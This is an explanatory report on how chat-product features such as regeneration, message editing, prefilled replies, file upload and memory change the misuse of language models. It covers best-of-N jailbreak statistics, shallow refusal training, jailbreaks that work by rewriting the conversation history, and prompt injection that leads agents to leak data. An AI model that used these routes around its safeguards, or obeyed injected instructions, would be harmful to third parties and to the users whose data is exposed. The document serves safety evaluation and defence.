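# Product interface features and the misuse of language models

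## What a product adds to a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. They place other software between the model and the user, including the company's standing instructions, a record of earlier messages, tools that read files, filters that look for harmful content, and a retry button. Nearly all of this software exists for convenience or protection, but some of it also changes what people can attempt when they want to misuse a model, whether to get help with a weapon or to steal data from someone else's account. Safety researchers often test the bare model, which is the model without a product's instructions, filters, tools and stored data.

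### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a chat window, the product's software first puts it into a longer text, called the context, for the model to process. Several things can happen to that text before an answer appears. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the steps in a typical chat product, which are roughly as follows.

1. The software puts the system prompt first. These are instructions that the product's operator places before the user's conversation.
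2. It adds the conversation so far, the contents of any uploaded files, material from a web search or from stored memories, and the new question.
3. An input filter, if the product has one, checks the request and can stop it.
4. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A sampling rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again, until the reply is complete.
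5. An output filter may check the reply and withhold or replace it.
6. The software displays the reply. If the reply is a command for a tool, such as a web search, the software carries out the command, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

Lin separates three meanings of "memory", a word that causes confusion here. The first is the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which hold a compressed and lossy trace of the training data and stay fixed while people use the model. The second is the context, a short-term store that lasts only as long as the software keeps sending it. The third is records outside the model, such as user profiles, logs and saved notes, from which the software picks items to insert into later contexts. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name is normally using these outside records, not information about the user stored in its weights.

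A saved memory, an uploaded report and the company's own instructions all reach the model in the same context. Outsiders can seldom see all of it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, every conversation in the Claude apps starts with a system prompt. Anthropic publishes the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the others.

### Refusal, and why the same request can get different answers

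A model that has only learned to continue text will continue a harmful request too. Developers therefore train it further, on example answers and on ratings of its replies, until it declines certain requests. Lin argues that this refusal training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not the removable screen in front of a neutral machine that people often picture. A filter, by contrast, is a separate program that an operator can add or remove without retraining the model. Here, "safeguards" means protections that, like filters, sit outside the model's own training. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that it was trained to refuse.

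Refusal training has changed over time. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company trained its earlier models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the user's prompt. This approach works for plainly harmful requests but handles ambiguous ones badly. When OpenAI asked its o3 model for the electrical details of setting off a firework, o3 treated the request as innocent and supplied them all. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training on the safety of the answer rather than the request. It penalised replies that broke its safety policies, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and rewarded the remaining replies for being helpful. GPT-5 declined to give the firework details and suggested consulting safety standards and manufacturers' data instead. OpenAI also found that GPT-5's unsafe replies were less severe.

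Neither method works as a fixed rule, because the reply is still sampled. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. If a refusal and an answer both have some probability, the same request can produce either one at temperatures above zero.

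Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between tries. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices). A second language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single try matched the majority label 92.5% of the time.

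The changes in label were often between a refusal and a partial answer. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and it is unclear how much harm those could do. Requests about self-harm were the most stable. A higher temperature made the models' decisions less consistent but did not make the models more compliant overall. Full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature tested, perhaps because the replies were less coherent. The models were far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so the percentages do not apply to those larger models.

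Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation either. Larsen still saw the label change for about 5 to 12% of requests at zero, partly because the judging model was inconsistent and partly, it seems, because of rounding differences in the hardware. Cohere's *Temperature*, a guide for developers who use its models, nonetheless states that zero always yields the same output. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a best effort at the same reply, even with a fixed seed. A request refused on the first try may therefore be answered on the fifth, and the chance of getting at least one answer grows with the number of tries.

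### Chat product, API and downloaded weights

People access models in several ways, which we call surfaces. Surfaces differ most in how much they leave to the user.

In a chat product, the company decides nearly everything. It writes the system prompt, picks the sampling settings and chooses which version of the model answers. The user supplies messages and files and can change some visible settings. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a chain of command with the model's developer first, the organisation that deploys the model second and the user last. Style settings and preset personas do little to change that order, although some products let users write a system prompt for their own chatbot.

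An API, or application programming interface, lets developers send text to a model from their own programs and receive its replies. The developer controls much of the context. The company's chat system prompt is absent, and the developer may write another or use none. As Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, the Claude API by default keeps no record between requests, so the developer's software sends the whole conversation every time and can include earlier replies that Claude didn't write. On some models the developer can also write a prefill, which is text that serves as the opening of the model's reply. But the company still runs the model on machines it controls and can change what the API allows. Every Claude model after the 4.5 generation rejects prefills. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 can refuse requests that set the temperature, and Claude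 Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer alters an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it outside the company's control. Lin reports that in the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, filters on the company's servers monitor prompts and replies and interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics. People who download R1 avoid those filters but still get the censorship trained into the weights. Users can also change that censorship. Some groups have retrained the model on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and others have edited the weights directly, in both cases largely preserving its other abilities. Refusals of dangerous requests likewise depend partly on the weights and partly on filters. The *International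 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor open-weight models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that their developers seldom report any tests of resistance to tampering. A missing button or a blocked prefill doesn't restrict someone who has the weights, so decisions about interface features matter mainly when people use a model through a company's service.

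### Two kinds of attacker

In the simplest case, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the model was trained to refuse. The user sees every reply, can rephrase and retry, and can use any controls the interface offers. The company is trying to prevent this misuse, and the people at risk are third parties.

The other attacker is an outsider, and here the user is the victim. In an attack called prompt injection, the outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for somebody's assistant to read it. The model receives this material in the same context as the user's real instructions, so it may act on the wrong ones. The outsider usually controls only that one piece of material and may never see the reply, but the session may have access to the victim's files or mailbox, which the outsider could not otherwise reach.

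Protection against one of these attackers may do nothing to stop the other. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but an injected instruction to forward a message can look ordinary. In October 2026 Anthropic restricted the web tool of its hosted agents to addresses that had already appeared in the session, such as in the user's message or in a search result. The tool no longer accepts an address that appears only in the model's output. The company cited the risk of data exfiltration, because a manipulated agent could otherwise send out private data as part of a web address. The rule makes such theft harder for the outsider but does not affect a user who wants forbidden instructions.

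Test results need the same separation, and they also need to state how many attempts the testers allowed, because a success rate is hard to interpret without that number. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt injection was succeeding less often over time, but that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

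### Six features and the attack surface

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can feed input to it or take output from it. ("Surface" can also have a narrower meaning, one way of reaching a model.) Each of the six features below adds such a point or gives an attacker more control over an existing one.

| Feature | Ordinary use | What it changes for an attacker | Who gains |
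|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration: asking for a new reply to the same request | Getting a better draft | More attempts, each a fresh sample | The user |
| Conversation editing: changing earlier messages | Correcting a mistake or trying another line of discussion | Control over the context and, where the software permits it, over text that the model processes as its own earlier replies | The user |
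| Prefilling: writing the opening of the reply | Fixing a format or skipping a preamble | Control over the first words of the reply itself | The user, chiefly through an API |
| File upload | Asking about a document or an image | A new input channel, which can also carry a stranger's instructions | Both |
| Memory: notes that the product keeps between conversations | Not having to repeat preferences and facts | Persistence: text planted once can return in later sessions | Both, the outsider especially |
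| Exposed reasoning: showing the model's intermediate working | Checking an answer or finding an error | More information about how the model handles a request, and material for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) | The user, or a rival developer |

Closing one of these points usually takes something away from legitimate users. A prefill guaranteed how a reply would begin. Anthropic now advises developers to ask for a format in the system prompt, but warns that this gives no such guarantee, so their code has to check the result. Hiding the model's reasoning has a similar drawback. By default, the Claude API now returns the thinking block, which carries that reasoning, with its text left empty, and developers must request a summary to read any of it. In Anthropic's example, a one-letter answer uses 32 output tokens, and the developer pays for reasoning that isn't shown.

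### What a test without these features leaves open

Researchers who test a model without these features can't infer from the result how often the product would comply with harmful requests, or even whether it would comply more or less often than the model alone. Suppose they send 500 harmful requests to a bare model, once each, and it complies with five, or 1%. In the product, an output filter might catch all five. But the product's users can also regenerate the 495 refusals, upload files that the test never included, and come back the next day to a system that has saved notes about them.

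Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that a product may inherit a model's risk, but the conclusions of a safety test on the model do not automatically apply to the product. They give the example of an office assistant that can search a company's documents and send email. A good score for the underlying model on prompt injection does not establish that the assistant will keep those documents confidential. Conversely, strict access controls can make a bad score matter less, because a manipulated assistant cannot leak a file that it has no permission to open. The paper is a position piece by three Microsoft practitioners and reports no measurements of its own.

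There is direct evidence that the interface affects a model's answers even to harmless questions. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to chat products and to the closest matching APIs, and the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. They divided the path of a request into nine layers and could hold some of them constant, but they could not see the serving systems or the exact model version behind each chat product. Their tests covered knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, but did not measure whether a chat product refuses dangerous requests more or less often than its API does.

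## Regeneration and the effect of repeated attempts

When a model refuses a harmful request, the user can press the regenerate button to get another reply. The text before the reply hasn't changed, so the new reply is drawn from roughly the same probabilities as the first.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a model answers a certain harmful request with probability p on each try, and suppose the tries are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the next. The model refuses once with probability 1 − p, and it refuses n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one answer in n tries is therefore:

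1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of getting at least one is 9.6% after 10 attempts and 63.4% after 100. The total rises because the user has more chances, while the risk on each attempt stays the same.

A safety test usually reports an average over many requests, but the formula applies to the value of p for a single request, not to an average. If half the requests in a set never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average is 1%, but no number of attempts can raise the share of requests that succeed above 50%.

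| Tries per request | Every request succeeds 1% of the time | Half never succeed, half succeed 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50.0% |

A single-try test can't show whether all requests are equally likely to succeed or some are more likely to succeed than others. Using the average success rate to calculate the chance of at least one success over repeated tries gives the right answer only if all requests are equally likely to succeed. Otherwise the answer is too high. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2025, first released in 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues found that success against leading models of the time kept rising over thousands of automated tries.

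### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

To measure success after 1,000 tries, a tester has to generate and judge up to 1,000 replies for every request, which is expensive. One shortcut is to try each request 100 times, use its observed success rate as p and apply the formula to each request separately. This avoids the problem with averages but is inaccurate for requests that rarely succeed. A request that has a 0.5% chance of succeeding on each try has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The tester would then set p to zero, and the formula would give the request no chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries, when the real chance is 99.3%. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm that the shortcut is biased.

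Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead modelled how the chances vary from one request to another. They assume that each request has its own fixed p and that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve. Averaging the chance of n straight refusals over this distribution gives an approximation for large n:

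success rate after n tries ≈ 1 − C × n^(−α)

Here C is a constant that depends on α and β. The share of requests without a single success shrinks as a power of the number of tries, and α sets the speed. Suppose 40% of requests are still without a success after 100 tries. If α is 0.4, going to 1,000 tries multiplies that share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.40, which leaves 16%. If α is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.63 and 25% remain. (One sentence in the paper links a small α to fast growth, but its equations give the reverse.)

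The researchers count the successes for each request and choose the α and β that make those counts most probable. Zero successes in 100 tries then counts as evidence that a request's chance of success is low, not as proof that it is zero. The version that generally worked best starts from the success rate measured at 100 tries and uses α only to extend it.

Feng and colleagues tested the predictions on 159 harmful requests, using twelve combinations of three automated attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges. They predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries from 100 tries per request and compared it with the measured rate. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the shortcut. In the worst case, the method predicted 82.5% and the shortcut 67.0%, while the measured rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low and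 two were too high, so the method tended to understate the risk, though usually only slightly.

The team also simulated traffic closer to what a company would see, in which some requests get one try and others get dozens. With an average of about 50 tries per request, the forecasts for 200 tries on GPT-4.1-mini were off by up to 5.8 points.

A fitted curve applies to one set of requests, one attack method, one language model and one judge, and changing any of them can change the forecast. The Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success above zero, so the predicted success rate always climbs towards 100% as the number of tries grows, but the second case in the table above stops at 50%. The Beta model may still forecast well over a tenfold range, as it did here, but it can't establish whether some requests would fail however many times they were tried.

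Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same weakness in a closely related method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Even with unlimited data, its forecast may not reach the true rate if the real chances don't follow a Beta distribution. They checked the method against 10,000 tries per problem on programming tasks, mathematics and harmful requests. It came closer to the measured rates than the usual approach of fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They also made more tries on the problems that had succeeded least often, because results over many tries depend almost entirely on those. The difference between succeeding once in 1,000 tries and once in 100,000 matters far more than the difference between 25% and 75%, since a request with either of those higher rates will almost certainly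 succeed within 100 tries. With 10,000 tries per problem, they couldn't measure chances below about one in 10,000.

Chances that small matter to a company with millions of users even if nobody presses regenerate. If 100,000 people each send one request that has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such risks from small tests. The team, mostly from Anthropic, found that requests a model nearly always refuses can still have a small chance of getting useful instructions, and that the highest chance in a batch of requests grows predictably with the size of the batch. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Such forecasts are too imprecise for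 setting an exact limit, but a developer can use them to learn that a failure absent from a small test is likely to appear after release.

### What the judge counts as success

Every success rate above depends on which replies count as successes. When there are thousands of replies, testers usually leave that decision to a program called a judge, which may be a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.

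In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues reported an experiment similar to pressing regenerate 100 times. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, without changing the wording. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They then used each of three judges to count the requests that had succeeded at least once.

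| Judge | Basis of the decision | Requests counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| Trained classifier | A risk score learned from human comparisons of replies | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | Whether the reply refuses, and how specific and convincing it is | 50% |
| Manual inspection | One author's informal judgement | about 42% |

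The keyword result means only that each request got at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase. Some of these replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Even so, the lowest figure is far above the result for single tries. When the same team sent the same 50 requests to the same model once each, all three judges counted no successes.

These two results are compatible. If every request had the same chance of success, 42% after 100 tries would mean about 0.54% per try. A test of 50 requests, one try each, would then have a 76% chance of producing no successes. The real chances surely differ between requests, so 0.54% is only illustrative. Llama 2 is also a small model from 2023, the team ran the experiment once, and the manual count had no formal criteria. The experiment is good evidence that a model that refuses repeatedly can still answer occasionally,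 but it doesn't provide an estimate for current products.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that the judge wrongly reports a success, and the same formula applies. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of unsuccessful replies. If its mistakes are independent, it would report success on 39.5% of requests with 50 tries per request, even if the model never complied. With 100 tries the figure would be 63.4%, the same as a perfect judge would report for a model that complies 1% of the time.

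*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how often judges make such mistakes. It collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under several attack methods, then compared four widely used judges with those labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. The paper also corrected the reported success rates for replies that a judge had wrongly flagged. In one comparison, the correction moved the attack method that relied most on mass sampling from the highest success rate to the lowest.

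The judges' accuracy was near chance, but people had labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and the judges would have been right far more often on a full set of replies. Still, the outcome of a repeated-attempt test depends on flagged replies, since a single one is normally enough to count the whole request as a success. Using several judges together did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

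Testers therefore need to state the judge as well as the attempt budget (the number of tries allowed). *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of model evaluation and safety, found that organisations differ on both, which makes their results hard to compare. It recommends that testers report results at attempt budgets fixed in advance. A tester who can pick the budget afterwards can make the same model look robust or fragile. The budget can also change which attack looks more dangerous. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, the method that did worse on a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

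### How many tries a test needs

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (April 2026), Luo and Gowda generated between one and five replies to each request with several small models. More replies revealed more harmful behaviour, but much of the increase came with the first few extra replies. They suggest three replies per request as a practical compromise between computation and coverage.

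That advice is hard to extend beyond their experiment. If every request had a 1% chance of success on each try, five tries would give 4.9%, almost five times the result of one try, so the curve would hardly bend. A curve that flattens within five tries suggests that some requests succeed easily and early, while others have chances too low for five tries to reveal. The harder requests are the ones that matter for someone who can try a hundred times. The data were also limited. Luo and Gowda used simple rules to judge replies, and with three tries per request they had only four successful replies from their Gemma model.

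Larsen, whose experiment with 20 tries per request showed how often a model's response changes, also estimated how many tries a persistent user would need. The estimate covers only the 454 combinations of a request and a model, 13% of the 3,504 tested, in which the model complied fully at least once in 20 tries. The median expected number of tries before the first full answer was two, and in 69% of these cases it was five or fewer. These low numbers partly reflect how the group was selected. A request with a 1% chance of full compliance on each try would have been left out 82% of the time. Requests for copyrighted text, which had the highest compliance rate, may also make up a good part of the group.

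Larsen's advice on sample sizes is meant to help testers get a stable majority verdict. For example, three tries per request give about 95% agreement with the verdict from all 20. This makes a benchmark more repeatable, but it doesn't serve the purpose of a misuse test. If a model refuses a request seven times out of ten, the majority verdict is "refused", even though a misuser would get three answers from those ten tries.

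### From repeated sampling to a regenerate button

No public study appears to measure how regeneration affects misuse inside a live chat product. The experiments above used open models on the researchers' own machines or models behind an API. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), comes fairly close. The group held conversations in ChatGPT through accounts for three invented users, using 60 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. It then repeated each test 20 times, through the API rather than with the regenerate button, and counted 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. Because the 53% is a share of all replies, it doesn't show how many of the 60 prompts produced at least one harmful reply in 20 tries.

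Without such a study, the laboratory results can only suggest what a regenerate button might do. The most obvious difference between the laboratory and a chat product is the number of tries. If it takes 20 seconds to generate and skim a reply, 100 tries take about half an hour and 10,000 take more than two days. Tens of tries are easy by hand, and a determined person might manage hundreds, but results at 1,000 or 10,000 tries apply to someone with a program and API access. Some developers publish results for several numbers of tries, and the smaller numbers are usually the relevant ones for a chat product.

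The misuser also has to recognise a good answer among the bad ones. A program that makes thousands of attempts needs an automated judge, which is prone to the same false alarms as the judges researchers use. A person who reads the replies may not be able to tell correct instructions from plausible nonsense if they lack the knowledge to do the dangerous thing themselves. Published success rates rarely account for this difficulty. The people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for instance, counted a reply as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked.

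Tries in a product may not be independent either. If the software always picks the most probable token, or if a filter blocks the request before it reaches the model, a hundred retries may be little more likely to succeed than one. If the user sends the request again as a new message instead of regenerating the reply, the earlier refusal stays in the context and can influence the next reply. A person who rewords the request after each refusal may also raise the chance of success with each attempt. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such adaptive attempts from their method, and Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to people who don't adapt. Both sets of forecasts could therefore be too low for a skilled and patient attacker.

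Companies can also stop repeated attempts early. A message cap only slows a patient user, while an account ban ends the attempts from that account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful queries frequently got accounts suspended. The paper doesn't report how many queries it took, and researchers who submit harmful material in bulk are probably easier to notice than one person pressing a regenerate button.

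A simple extension of the formula shows how much a ban could matter. Suppose each try succeeds with chance p, and after each failed try the company closes the account with chance b. The chance of getting an answer before the ban is:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × b)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and a 5% chance of leading to a ban (b), both figures invented for this example, the user has about a 17% chance of getting an answer before being banned. Without bans, the chance would reach 63% after 100 attempts, and the user would eventually get an answer. A user who can open five accounts, one after another, has about a 60% chance even with bans. The protection bans offer therefore depends on how quickly the company notices repeated refusals and how hard it is to get a new account, and there seem to be no public figures for either.

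## Prefilled replies and edited conversations

A user who can write part of the model's side of a conversation changes the probabilities of its next output, whereas pressing regenerate only draws again from the same probabilities. The user can prefill the opening of the next reply or edit the conversation record to include whole replies the model never gave. Both methods work because a language model continues from all the text in its context, whoever wrote it.

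### How a model continues words it did not write

Let x stand for everything in the context before the reply begins, and let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is a product with one factor per token:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor depends on the context and the reply so far, but not on how that reply was produced. If a user writes the first k tokens, the model begins at token k + 1, and its probabilities for that token are the same as if it had sampled the first k itself.

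Chat software marks each message as the user's or the assistant's, and developers train models to treat the two differently. But the marks are part of the text, and whoever assembles the text decides where they go, so a message marked as the assistant's may not have come from the model. The model may still react to a passage whose style or content differs from its usual replies, but it has no independent record to check the passage against.

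Letting users write the start of a model's reply can greatly reduce refusals. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 0.1% chance of starting its reply to a harmful request as if it will help, and a 90% chance of giving a full answer after such a start. The chance of an answer on each try is then 0.09%, so a user who could only regenerate replies would need about 770 tries for an even chance of getting one. A user who could write the start of the reply would have a 90% chance on the first try. Whether real models behave like this depends on how much effect refusal training still has once a reply has begun.

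### Why the first words of a reply matter so much

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) presented evidence that the effect is concentrated at the very start. It compared models that had gone through safety training with the base models they came from. At each position t in a reply, both models give a probability to every token v in the vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

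D(t) = Σ P_trained(v) × log [P_trained(v) ÷ P_base(v)]

The sum runs over all tokens v, and D(t) is zero where the two models' predictions are identical. For both the Llama and Gemma models in the study, D(t) was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

The same paper also found that when a base model with no safety training starts its reply with a typical refusal phrase, the rest of the reply is likely to be safe too, because text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the probabilities of its opening words, a shortcut that the paper says current training probably exploits. *SafeThinker* (2026) formalizes the consequence that, after some early position, the trained model's probabilities are approximately what they were before the training.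 If a reply gets past that position without a refusal, a model with this weakness is unlikely to stop.

Training on complete refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, mainly affects the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the same tendency to continue consistently. During training, the penalty for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1% and, once that word is in place, gives each later word 95%. The penalty is about 4.6 for the first word and 0.05 for each later one. The model learns almost nothing from the later words, since it would have produced them anyway. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining how the training signal fades along a reply,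 and describes the later positions as places where safety training started but did not finish.

If that is right, the weakness comes from the training method, and different training should reduce it. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) compared several methods. Direct preference optimisation and negative preference optimisation, which both use judgements about good and bad replies, mainly changed the first few tokens. Training on example answers, including extra ones added to reduce the weakness, had a larger effect that was spread more evenly along the reply.

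*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured the difference in another way, by calculating how much safety training had lowered the probability of each token in unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 on a logarithmic scale for the comparison models and 9.0 for models trained in stages. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, the comparison models typically gave the next unsafe token about 1/27 of its former probability, and the staged models about 1/8,000. Even the comparison models kept some resistance well into the reply, so "shallow" safety training is a matter of degree.

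Such measurements require both the base model and the trained one, and companies that keep their weights private rarely offer either, so the evidence comes from open models. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models, but it is harder to say how far this holds for the leading commercial ones.

### Editing a message and writing the model's reply

Most chat products let people edit a message they sent earlier. The software then sets aside everything after that message and generates a new reply. The edited message is still the user's own, and the user could have typed the same words in the first place, but editing lets them choose where to restart the conversation. Earlier exchanges stay in the context, and a refusal that followed the edited message is removed.

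Users have much more control when they can write the model's side of the conversation, but chat products seldom allow it. The table compares a typical chat product, the Claude API with recent models, and a model run from downloaded weights.

| What the user can write | Typical chat product | Claude API, recent models | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own earlier messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
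| The model's earlier replies | No | Yes, with some limits | Yes |
| The opening of the next reply | No | No | Yes |

Even the ordinary edit button can weaken a safeguard. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats in its consumer apps, as a last resort when a user was persistently harmful or abusive and attempts to redirect the conversation failed. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) presents this mainly as part of the company's research on AI welfare. Anthropic was unsure whether its models have any moral status and wanted an easy precaution in case they do, though it also saw some relevance to safeguards. In tests before release, Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when given the option.

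After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it, but can immediately start another chat or edit an earlier message and continue in a new branch, which keeps everything before that message. Anthropic kept the editing option so that people wouldn't lose long conversations that mattered to them. Ending a chat was never meant to be a strong barrier to misuse, and it can't be one while users can edit earlier messages.

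The Claude API requires developers to edit the conversation after some refusals. Classifiers check the reply while the model is generating it, and if they detect a likely breach of policy, the reply stops with a refusal code. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* instructs developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or to clear the whole history, because the refusals will otherwise continue. Without a rule like this, one false alarm could make a long conversation unusable. Removing the turn doesn't switch off the classifiers, and Anthropic warns that the same model will usually refuse the request again if a developer resends it. But because the rule makes editing the history a normal part of using the API, Anthropic can't simply prohibit it.

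That instruction covers refusals by the classifiers. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, and the developer's software may keep it, delete it or replace it.

### Prefilling and its withdrawal from the Claude API

Prefilling began as a convenience. In an older version of the Claude API, a developer sent the whole conversation as one string of text, with each speaker's lines labeled, and could leave the assistant's last line half written for the model to finish. The newer version split the conversation into separate messages but still let a developer end the list with one in the assistant's role. Anthropic documented this publicly under the heading "Putting words in Claude's mouth".

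Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the time of Claude 3.5, recommended prefilling for several everyday purposes. A program that needed data in JSON format could start the reply with JSON's opening curly bracket, and the model would continue with the data instead of writing an introduction. In a role-play, starting the reply with a character's name helped the model stay in character through a long conversation. According to the guide, a few prefilled sentences could vastly improve performance in some cases.

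Anthropic stopped supporting prefills with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Older models still accept them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists what developers had used prefills for and suggests a substitute for each use.

| Past use of a prefill | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Fixing an output format | The structured outputs feature, or plain instructions with retries |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt |
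| Steering around unnecessary refusals | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the point where the reply stopped |
| Repeating reminders in long conversations | Reminders in the user's messages or through tools |

Anthropic's stated reason is that models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions, so most uses no longer need a prefill. It does not mention safety. But the list shows that developers had used prefills to get around refusals they considered mistaken, and prefills can presumably get around justified refusals too.

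Developers who used prefills to get structured data can use structured outputs instead. They supply a schema, which describes the fields the data must contain, and Anthropic guarantees that the reply will match it, whereas a prefill could fix only the first characters of a reply. Anthropic moved the feature out of beta a week before it released Opus 4.6. Developers who used prefills for tone or role-play have no equally firm replacement and must rely on instructions.

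To resume an interrupted reply, developers used to place the unfinished text in the model's own turn, and the model continued from the last word. Now they quote that text in a user message, where it is labelled as the user's, and the model begins a new reply. The model therefore writes the first words of the reply itself, and refusal training has the most effect on those words.

The restriction applies only to the last message in the conversation. Anthropic notes that developers can still add assistant messages elsewhere. Some software needs this to restore a saved conversation or to show the model examples of good answers.

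### Client-held and server-held history

An API can handle conversation history in two ways. With client-held history, the user's software stores the conversation and sends all of it with every request, as the Claude API requires by default. With server-held history, the provider stores the conversation, and the user's software sends only the new message and a conversation ID.

Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, a March 2025 disclosure, identified letting the client hold the conversation history as a basic weakness. Most providers had chosen this design so that any of their machines could handle any request without looking up stored records. Microsoft pointed out that it also lets the user rewrite the model's earlier replies, and that many systems accepted the history with minimal validation. Their developers focused safety work on the user's latest message and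 in effect trusted everything before it.

Microsoft tested 20 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. It described 11 tasks but listed only ten in its table of results. The testers tried each task up to five times on each model, checked the outputs by hand, and counted the task as a success if any try worked. Eighteen models completed at least six of the ten tasks. The other two, both Llama 2 models and the oldest Llama versions in the test, completed none.

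The table counts a task as a success if any of five tries works, so a task that works 20% of the time on each try has a 67% chance of being counted. A tick can therefore mean that the model usually refused. The tasks ranged from weapons instructions to a rant full of swearing and a story with a knife fight, and many models would write the last two if asked directly. Microsoft reported no results for the same tasks with an unaltered history, so it is unclear how many of the successes the alteration caused. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and several are no longer available.

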